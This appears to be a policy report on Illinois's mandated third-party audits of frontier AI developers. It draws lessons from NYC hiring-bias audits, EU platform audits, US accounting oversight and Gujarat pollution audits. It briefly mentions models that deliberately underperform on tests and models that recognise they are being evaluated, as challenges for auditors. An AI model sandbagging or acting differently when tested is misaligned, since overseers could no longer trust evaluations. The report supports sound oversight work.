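The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering people, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. The government judged that certifying or registering people had the most potential in the near term, but that it might be premature to set up a regulated industry body and professional standard. It instead planned to bring professional bodies and other organizations together to write a voluntary code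 of ethics, define the necessary skills and work out what information auditors need. Certification or registration could follow, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing was relatively mature.

The UK government was more doubtful about the other two options, certifying processes and accrediting firms. Certifying a process, such as a bias audit, might wrongly imply that experts agreed on how to do it, and would make it harder for firms to change their methods as the field improved. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, it took an average of six months to a year, and the cost deterred many firms. Accrediting firms was difficult because their services varied so much and few suitable standards existed. Certificates in AI assurance were already on sale, but the government found their quality hard to judge,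 and no UKAS-accredited organization issued any of them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT reached a similar conclusion after interviewing 15 professionals and experts. The interviewees agreed that people who assess AI need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience in managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each was necessary and who should certify it. Many supported certification, but the report concluded that it was "not a silver bullet", partly because certified people might still work inconsistently. It recommended modular certificates for proving expertise in particular areas.

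Both reports considered AI assurance as a whole, which in Britain employs about 12,500 people working on products from hiring tools to medical software. Frontier safety audits need far fewer people. If ten developers each needed an audit that took eight people four months, the work would total 320 person-months, or about 27 people working all year. If all ten audits ran at once, they would need 80 people. A panel of experts could interview all 80, so a state wouldn't have to wait for a national profession with its own exams and training courses.

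The warning about false agreement is more relevant to frontier audits, because researchers are still learning how to detect a model that deliberately does badly on a test. A certificate based on today's methods might be outdated within a year or two. A state could reduce that risk by approving auditors for short periods and for specific skills. One person might qualify to judge pathogen tests and another to judge cybersecurity, and the audit team would need someone qualified in each area the developer's framework covers.

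In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended that the government help create certifications for AI auditors. Its report, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in its analysis of AB 1405, also advised evaluators to show their work where no agreed standards existed, so that others could evaluate them. Until a certification scheme is ready, Illinois could follow that advice by asking auditors to publish their qualifications and methods.

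### Who could do the work

During the Illinois debate, Jeremy Kudon, director of the industry group American Innovators Network, said no U.S. company was accredited or credentialed to audit frontier models. A supporter of the bill replied that specialist firms and traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG already did the kind of work involved, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*. Both can be right, because several kinds of organization can do part of an Illinois audit, but no outside body has confirmed that any of them can do all of it.

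Large accounting firms have licensed staff, written independence rules, experience signing public audit opinions, and enough money to pay damages for serious mistakes, but they have far fewer people who can judge a pathogen test. Their commercial ties to AI companies are also growing. In 2024 PwC announced it would resell OpenAI's business chatbot and become the product's largest customer. In 2025 Deloitte announced it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 of its staff. If these deals rule out PwC as OpenAI's auditor and Deloitte as Anthropic's, each developer has fewer large firms to choose from.

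METR has tested frontier models for years. It said in 2025 that it had not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they had given it free access to models and computing credits. But it is small and specializes in a few risks, chiefly what AI agents can do without human help. An Illinois auditor must also examine biological risk, the security of model weights and the authority of senior staff.

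Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory founded in 2024, builds software for investigating how AI models behave. An auditor could use such tools to search thousands of records for signs that a model recognized it was being tested. But examining a model's behavior does little to prepare an auditor to find out whether an executive actually had the power to stop a release.

AVERI, the institute Brundage founded, mainly studies how frontier audits should work and campaigns for them. It could help write an auditing standard or train auditors. If it also became an auditor, it would have an interest in making the standard suit its own methods.

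The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, looks most like the beginning of a professional body because it has published a standard for evaluations, AEF-1. No law gives it power to examine or discipline auditors. An accreditation body could ask the Forum to help write a program for frontier audits, but the Forum's members would then be helping to set requirements they had to meet themselves.

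**Firms that audit hiring software** have the most experience selling AI audits required by law. An April 2025 committee analysis of AB 1405, reproduced by CalMatters, named Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI, and credited New York City's hiring law with much of the growth in AI auditing firms. Bias audits under that law mainly compare how often software selects people of different races and sexes. A firm can do this well without the biologists or security experts that a frontier audit needs.

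Few people have trained to combine these skills. The UK government and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that assurance firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. They also found that auditing a company's governance takes different skills from assessing a complex model. Teams that include both kinds of specialist are therefore the most realistic option for the first Illinois audits.

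### When the company chooses and pays

The Illinois Act calls its auditors third parties. The Ada Lovelace Institute reserves that term for reviewers who have no contract with the company, and calls an auditor under contract a second party. By the institute's definitions, Illinois requires second-party audits.

Illinois bars developers from making an auditor's fee depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire the firm that offers the least demanding audit and replace a strict auditor the following year. Every auditor will know that it could lose the next year's contract if it writes an unfavorable report.

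California's rules have the same weakness. They require an IVO to reach its conclusions free of the company's control, which prevents the company from editing the findings but not from hiring a different auditor for the next audit.

Accounting has stricter rules that a state could borrow. When a company listed on an American stock exchange changes its auditor, it must tell investors and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. Illinois could require the same of AI developers at almost no cost. Developers would then find it more embarrassing to dismiss an auditor who had found that a model was released without testing.

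Limits on income from a single client would be harder to copy. The international ethics code for accountants requires safeguards if a firm repeatedly gets more than 15 percent of its fees from one listed company or similar client. If all its clients paid the same amount, a firm would need at least seven to stay below that level. If only ten developers needed audits, only one specialist firm could have seven of them as clients. Other specialist firms would need plenty of other work, or the audits would go to large accounting firms that know less about AI. At first, it would be more practical to make auditors disclose what share of their income comes from the developer they audit.

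### Staff who change sides

Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, both used to work at OpenAI. Barring all former employees from auditing would exclude much of the available expertise, so the rules need to distinguish serious conflicts from minor ones.

California bars people from working on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they had material responsibility for what it covers. A biologist who left the developer's testing team 13 months ago could work on its audit under this rule, but she might still own shares in the company worth more than everything she earns as an auditor. AB 1405 forbids an auditor to have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, but it doesn't specify whether that covers shares held by each member of the team. The Illinois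 Act has a similar gap, although it requires the audit report to disclose team members' conflicts. Both states should ban anyone who owns shares in the developer from the audit team, since that person can easily sell the shares or work on a different audit.

Auditors also leave to work for developers. An auditor who hopes for such a job, probably at much higher pay, has a reason to avoid offending the developer. California's ban on job talks ends when the audit does, and Illinois has no rule on the subject in the section that creates the audit duty.

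The one-year ban that California's legislators dropped was meant to prevent collusion, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. That ban had to override a California law that generally protects people's freedom to change jobs. Congress avoided this problem for financial audits by restricting the audit firm rather than the person changing jobs. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. A similar rule for frontier audits could cover the executives who approve releases and the heads of safety teams.

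### Auditors who sell other services

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. An auditor in that position risks losing more than the audit fee if it upsets the client. For frontier AI, the other services might include writing the developer's safety framework, designing its release process or installing its chatbot for other companies.

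California's ban on auditing one's own work would prevent the most obvious conflicts. But if an audit firm earned $10 million a year installing the developer's chatbot in banks, AB 1405 would forbid the audit only if that relationship could reasonably be expected to impair the firm's independence. It probably could, but the firm itself would be the first to decide whether it did. Accounting firms may instead follow their profession's code, which lets them give an audit client many kinds of advice as long as the client's managers take responsibility for the decisions.

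Illinois bars auditors only from having a "financial interest". That arguably covers a firm that earns a commission on the developer's sales, but it may not cover one that wrote the developer's framework for a fixed fee. Illinois could adopt California's ban on auditing one's own work without reducing the supply of auditors much, since a firm could still advise some developers and audit others.

California's tougher rules may not protect Illinois audits. According to CalMatters, AB 1405 must not affect any audit required under another statute that takes effect before AB 1405. The Illinois audit duty begins a year before the California register, so an auditor could argue that Illinois audits are exempt.

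### Taking the choice away from the developer

Bans on particular conflicts of interest can't remove the basic problem that the developer picks the auditor. Anthropic's 2026 policy proposals, summarized in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), include a possible licensing system, grants for new evaluators, and government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. Under these proposals, evaluators could generally publish their concerns, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. In Illinois, a developer can impose confidentiality terms that may prevent auditors from publishing such concerns.

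Under a pooled system, each developer might pay $1 million into a state fund, and a state agency would use the money to hire an auditor for each company. The developer could object to an auditor that worked for a competitor, but couldn't choose a more lenient one. In a trial in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under reforms that included random assignment and payment from a central pool.

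The agency would need a list of competent auditors to assign, which Illinois doesn't have. The state could begin by letting developers propose an auditor and giving the emergency management agency 30 days to object. The agency would review perhaps ten proposals a year. It could ask each proposed team who would judge the pathogen test, whether any team member owned shares in the developer, and how much other work their firm did for the developer.

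## What happened when audits came before standards

Illinois followed other governments in requiring audits before anyone had settled how to do them. New York City did so for hiring software, the European Union for large online platforms, and the US Congress for company accounts. By contrast, pollution auditors in Gujarat had certificates and exact limits to check against, but still filed false reports. California also differed from Illinois because it wrote the rules for its cybersecurity audits before the duty began.

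| Audit duty | Criteria when audits began | Method | Who could audit | Who checked the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring software, 2023 | A ratio the city defined, with no pass mark | Mostly the auditor's choice | Anyone independent | Nobody routinely |
| EU online platforms, first reports 2024 | The text of the law, including many undefined words | European Commission rules, adopted after the law | Firms with proven expertise; no license | Nobody routinely |
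| US company accounts, 1933 | Accounting custom, little of it in writing | Voluntary guidance | Mostly state-licensed accountants | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat factories, 1996 | Numerical pollution limits | A fixed format for visits and samples | Firms the regulator certified | The regulator, rarely |
| California cybersecurity, first reports 2028 | 18 components of a security program | Existing professional standards | Anyone qualified, including an employee | Not yet tested |

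### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using software to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify the people they screen. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules after the law passed. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* commented on the department's second attempt at those rules. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, six months after the date set in the law.

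The rules mainly required auditors to divide the rate at which the software selected each group by the rate for the group it selected most often. If it selected 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women was 30/40, or 0.75. Auditors did this for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability. The city set no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very low one and keep using the software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose firm, Eticas, sells AI audits, drew on audits done under the law in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* and raised problems with the data, the groups covered and the ratios.

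Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found published audits at only 18, or fewer than 5 percent.

The other 373 employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some presumably used no such software, and the city's rules cover a tool only if it outweighs everything else in the decision or can override human judgment. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt from it, which is what the researchers meant by "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they did find reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Most hiring software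 may be fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result could also have stopped using the tool, or decided that the law didn't apply, and published nothing.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review calling New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The city department enforcing the law had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary of the review on the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). These cases matter most because job applicants who don't know about the software have no reason to complain.

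Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department handled complaints inconsistently, seldom looked for violations on its own, and didn't review the bias audits adequately. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. But for the law's first two years, an employer that ignored it faced almost no risk, and even cautious employers had little reason to worry about fines of at most $1,500 per violation.

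### The EU's platform audits

The Digital Services Act, an EU law of October 2022, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the law's most significant innovations, because outsiders had long been unable to verify what platforms disclosed about themselves. The European Commission did not adopt rules for conducting these audits, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), until a year and a day after the law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegated regulation laying down rules on the performance of audits*, the rules entered into force on February 22, 2024, about halfway through the first year that auditors had to examine.

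Auditors give each duty a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, they must recommend fixes and, where applicable, a timetable, according to Google's follow-up report. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

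#### What the first auditors did

The rules required auditors to state their criteria but didn't supply them. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the first reports and found that EY's audit of Facebook largely copied the law's text and added Meta's own definitions of the vague words. For instance, platforms must act against users who "frequently" post illegal content. Meta took this to mean at least seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. EY had agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case of EY calling one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

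The audit was still somewhat useful here, because the public learned Meta's definition and could object to it. But the approach made auditors miss problems. The law entitles users to a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't remember a user's choice of such a feed, which made the option of little practical use. EY didn't mention this problem.

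Holznagel also found little sign of ambitious testing. EY described inspecting a single submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt of complaints about illegal content. EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platforms' algorithms. Part of EY's explanation was that algorithms may not work as intended, even though that risk is a reason to examine them.

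The biggest gaps were in areas the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, because, they said, the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms, and suspects that the firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. The law doesn't expressly allow the practice. The 14 Facebook provisions included its duties to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. In December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a provisional finding that Meta had failed in those duties over scam advertisements, a risk that had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments.

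#### X changes its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting, a firm outside the Big Four. FTI examined duties that the Commission was investigating and was the only first-round auditor to give a negative conclusion on risk management. It reported, for example, that X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but couldn't produce it. FTI also tested whether X's terms were easy to read and disclosed the measure it used, so auditors could do better work under the same rules.

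X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the open investigation, and hired BDO for the second round. BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, whereas FTI had given an unfavorable one. Albert concedes that the law doesn't require a company to keep its auditor and that some EU audit rules require a change after a number of years. X may also have had reasons for switching that were unrelated to FTI's conclusion, but the audit rules didn't penalize the switch.

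#### The later rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of duties with a negative conclusion fell from 11 to 6 percent between the first two rounds of audits, while the share with a positive conclusion rose from 72 to 79 percent. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, though as a DSA auditor it has an interest in the system's reputation. The figures are hard to interpret because the second round included four services that hadn't been audited before, and X went from several negative conclusions to none after it changed auditors.

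Auditors also treated similar facts differently. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations, while EY cited the same factor as a reason to give Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, without changing its auditor. Some of that jump may come from the way KPMG counted, since Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each judgment to every duty in the article, so these numbers can't show whether Wikipedia got worse.

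The audits worked better where the law was specific. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content about the decision and how to challenge it, and 43 percent of the second-round reports contained a negative conclusion on that duty. The open-ended duties on risk received one of the highest numbers of "positive with comments" conclusions of any subject KPMG compared, which KPMG took as a sign that those duties need further guidance. Auditors gave no conclusion on these duties for several social media platforms because of open investigations.

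The Commission has published guidance on a different duty, protecting children. Its July 2025 guidelines turn the law's call for "appropriate and proportionate measures" into more definite expectations. For example, Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that a platform can no longer rely on users declaring their own age. The guidelines aren't binding, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies in the third round measured their child protection against them. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant for the second year in a row.

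So audit criteria became clearer within three rounds, at least for children's safety. It is less certain that the platforms became safer. The European Partnership for Democracy and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the first two sets of risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate (EPD's *The Digital Services Act*), although auditors' conclusions were improving over the same period.

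OpenAI will soon be audited under this system. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, which brings it under the yearly audit duty. Those audits will cover matters such as illegal content and the protection of children, and will overlap little with what Illinois requires.

### Did the mandate or the scandals produce accounting standards?

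The audit requirement for American companies is the usual example of one that produced its own standards, but it could rely on an established accounting profession, an advantage that AI audit requirements don't have. By the mid-1920s every state had a law for licensing accountants, and many large companies already bought audits voluntarily. The Securities Act of 1933 then required companies that sold securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant.

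However, accountants had no binding method for audits. Their professional body had helped write guidance on audit procedure since 1917, but auditors could ignore it, and no one inspected their work. During the Senate hearings on the bill, Senator Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of certified accountants, who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. In 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could require yearly audits of listed companies and set rules for their accounts.

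The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in 1938, when the treasurer of McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, uncovered a fraud that its auditors had missed. The company had reported assets of about $87 million, of which about $19 million didn't exist. Its president, a convicted swindler living under a false name, had invented both warehouses full of drugs and customers who owed the company money. Price Waterhouse had audited the company for years without visiting the warehouses or writing to the customers, because accepted practice at the time required neither.

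Within a year the accountants' professional body told auditors to observe the counting of stock and to confirm debts with the customers who owed them. In 1941 the SEC began to require every auditor to state whether the audit had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants didn't approve a general written set of those standards until 1948. For seven years federal rules used the phrase that Illinois uses now, even though the document it seems to refer to didn't exist yet.

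Five years of compulsory audits had not led auditors to inspect warehouses, but the McKesson & Robbins scandal did so within months. This is evidence that scandals produced the standards, though this one would probably have changed much less if audits had been optional, because companies could have responded to the new procedures by giving up audits. The mandate also gave the SEC power over auditors, so it could have written its own rules if the accountants had done nothing.

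Independent inspection of auditors took much longer. From the 1970s, accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Congress ended that system for listed companies 69 years after the original mandate, when it created the PCAOB in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom.

#### What the inspectors find now

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The most serious category in its reports covers audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Inspectors put 46 percent of the audits they examined in this category in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficiency doesn't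 necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte.

Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, reports the 2025 results for the largest firms:

| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | – | – | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | – | – | 33% |

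Such a sudden improvement has attracted suspicion. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a commentary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of about 17 percent. It also notes that the PCAOB published no study to explain the difference, although it had published one a year earlier. The inspectors have also been under pressure. The PCAOB survived an attempt to abolish it, then lost 9 percent of its budget and about 5 percent of its staff, according to Canadian Accountant. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026).

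Gentler inspections can't easily explain everything, because the same inspectors found serious faults in about a third of the audits they reviewed at BDO and Grant Thornton. They also faulted 66 percent of the brokerage audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Even with licensed auditors and decades of written standards, firms still sign many audits without enough evidence, and the public knows this only because inspectors review the files.

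### Gujarat's certified auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat had much of what critics say the Illinois Act lacks. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor had to visit three times, measure a set list of pollutants and send the results to the state regulator. Each audit team needed specified degrees in fields such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and a new certificate every two years. A firm couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports.

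The audits didn't work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with repeat measurements by independent engineers and found that 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed compliance. The results were worse for soot and dust from boilers. Auditors reported 93 percent of factories as within the limit, but the repeat measurements showed 59 percent over it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

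Prices help to explain why. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average. At that price many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements. A factory that wanted a clean report had no reason to pay for full measurements, and the regulator mostly ignored the reports because it didn't believe them.

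#### The experiment

The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, for two years. The changes came as a package:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
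- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant. Some of them were also auditing factories under the old system at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. Average pollution from factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those under the old one, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

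That last result is the most impressive, because no other precedent here shows that better auditing reduced the underlying harm. It probably depended on factories fearing the regulator, and accurate reports might have changed nothing without that fear. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the factories at least once.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, since a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor who expected checks would still want a reputation for leniency if factories chose whom to hire. The researchers also have some evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own, but it doesn't come from the random comparison.

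Under the new system, auditors still reported suspiciously many soot and dust readings just under the limit. Of their readings, 39 percent fell in that range, compared with 14 percent of the repeat measurements. The system also didn't get more factories to take part, and about 30 percent filed no audit each year. Parts of a frontier AI audit, such as assessing whether senior staff have real authority, are harder to repeat than a chimney reading.

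### California's cybersecurity audits

California has taken a slower route with audits of how businesses protect personal information. In 2020 its voters approved a privacy law that told a state agency to write the audit rules. The rules took effect in January 2026, and the duty reaches the biggest companies first. Ropes & Gray's *California’s CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026) sets out when each group must first certify to the agency that it has completed an audit:

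- April 1, 2028, for businesses with revenue above $100 million
- April 1, 2029, for those with $50 million to $100 million
- April 1, 2030, for those with less than $50 million

After that, every covered business must certify every year. The rules apply to businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, or that process a lot of it, such as sensitive information on more than 50,000 consumers (Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act*). The largest AI developers probably qualify, but the audit concerns the systems that hold personal information and wouldn't necessarily cover how developers protect model weights.

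No state board licenses the auditors who perform California's CCPA cybersecurity audits. An auditor must know cybersecurity and how to audit it, and must follow accepted professional standards. Wilson Elser's *California’s CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* lists the bodies whose standards count, including the AICPA, the PCAOB, ISO and ISACA (an association of information technology auditors). The standards requirement is easy to apply because all of these organizations had published standards before California wrote its rules. The rules also list 18 components to check, such as access controls and activity logging, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Adopts Regulations on Cybersecurity Audits*.

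California could have required AI auditors to have the same knowledge it requires of cybersecurity auditors, but it couldn't have pointed them to equally established standards. Its cybersecurity rules are also less strict about independence than Illinois's AI rules, since the auditor may be an employee. Auditors may not design or run anything they audit, and internal auditors must report to someone outside the cybersecurity team (BDO's *California CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Requirement*). An employee might still hesitate to embarrass the company. The first reports aren't due until 2028, so there is no evidence yet on whether the years of preparation led to better audits.

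### When early audits got better

The lack of standards weakened the early audits, but it didn't determine which systems improved. A bad standard can make an audit a formality as easily as having no standard. The EU and New York City both wrote detailed rules after passing their laws. The EU's audits got better on child safety because the Commission later published guidance that auditors could use to challenge a company's own interpretation. New York City's ratio was precise from the beginning, but it measured little, and the city required nothing of employers whose software did badly.

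It also mattered whether outsiders could tell who had to be audited. The Commission publishes a list of the platforms it has designated, so anyone can notice a missing report. New York City let employers decide whether they had to be audited and kept no list. Illinois is closer to the EU in this respect, because its large developers must file yearly disclosure statements starting in 2027.

Qualified auditors were necessary but not sufficient. Gujarat's auditors had the right degrees, and the accounting firms that audited the platforms had more experience of assurance than anyone else. But they all worked for clients who could replace them. Auditors in Gujarat reported much more honestly once their clients lost that power and someone began to repeat their measurements. Financial auditing suggests that such checks have to be permanent, since inspectors still find serious faults in audits more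 than 20 years after inspections began.

Finally, audit results need to go to someone with the power to act on them. Factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. X could disregard FTI's criticism with little immediate consequence, since the Commission hadn't said what it would do about an unfavorable audit. The SEC had that kind of power over company accounts from 1934, but it learned that auditors weren't visiting warehouses only after a fraud involving drugs that didn't exist. A regulator that regularly repeated a few audits could have found that out earlier with a few warehouse visits.

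## Whether to require audits now or wait for standards

The flaws in New York City's and the EU's first audits are a good reason to ask whether Illinois should have waited for standards. Its legislators overwhelmingly supported the bill, which passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. But the trade associations that opposed the audit requirement raised problems that remain unsolved despite that support.

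### The case for waiting

Besides the lack of time, NetChoice objects in Bos's testimony that Illinois set a start date without assigning anyone to write a method, approve auditors or decide which standards count as "generally accepted". A developer could spend all of 2027 preparing and still find no accepted standard on January 1, 2028. It would then have to hire an auditor whose work the state might later reject, or hire nobody and risk a penalty.

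After the bill passed, Bos asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto it or at least strike section 10(d), which contains the audit duty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, also wanted a veto, and its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) warns of inconsistent evaluations and "process for process's sake". Suppose two developers each run a pathogen test and then train the model further before releasing it. One developer's auditor checks only the dates on the forms and finds nothing wrong. The other's compares the tested version with the released one and reports a material deviation. The developer with the better auditor then looks worse, even though both did the same thing.

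Weak audits could also do more harm than having none. Few readers can tell a thorough report from a superficial one, so a weak audit is harder to notice than a missing one. Legislators who believe that auditors are handling the problem may not return to it. Catastrophes are also rare, and after ten years without one, good and useless auditors would have the same record. Accountants learned about flaws in their methods from frauds such as McKesson & Robbins, but waiting for a catastrophe to expose a flawed pathogen test would be unacceptable.

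TechNet objected that without national standards, private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety, as Schweikert reported. In effect, a firm paid by the developer would decide what the law means. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) told the bill's Senate sponsor that there were too few qualified auditors and that Illinois should first see how California's and New York's laws worked. Those laws require disclosure but not audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lends some independent support to starting with disclosure. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

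The arguments about cost are weaker. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, but the $500 million revenue threshold exempts companies that would struggle to pay for an audit. Kudon argues more persuasively that more companies will pass the threshold as the industry grows. NetChoice predicts that developers will move to less restrictive states, but most leading developers are already based outside Illinois, and moving probably wouldn't help a company that still offered its models there.

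### The case for acting now

In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, says that without audits, developers "grade their own homework". Wisor testified that three leading developers had reported their models could give meaningful help with building a biological weapon. Those findings came from the companies' own evaluations, and the public also has to rely on the companies to find out whether the safeguards work.

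The bill's sponsors argued more broadly against waiting for trouble. Senator Mary Edly-Allen compared AI to the "wild, wild West" and said legislators couldn't repeat their approach to social media. Representative Daniel Didech described the bill as protection against the most catastrophic risks. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. These are good reasons to regulate, but they don't show that auditors will be ready.

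The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the trade associations' argument weak because the 2028 start leaves time to prepare, the law will encourage people to develop expertise and standards, and the required audit is modest. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the preparation time at about a year and a half.

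The best of these replies is that the audit is limited in scope. An auditor can establish as fact whether a company ran a test before a release, without deciding how much risk is acceptable. This addresses much of TechNet's concern about subjective judgments, but not all of it, because the auditor must also assess whether senior staff have real authority.

A legal duty to audit may not be enough to create an auditing profession. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that professions form after somebody finds a way to measure a new technology. They co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from demand for audits. Two of their examples are Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, and the Chicago Board of Trade's system for grading grain.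 Both began as private efforts, because insurers wanted fewer fires and grain buyers wanted to know what they were getting.

AI customers have less reason to pay for checks on catastrophic risk, because most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers to them. The market therefore probably won't produce these audits by itself, which is a good argument for requiring them by law. For the same reason, customers may not complain about poor audits, so the state would have to judge their quality.

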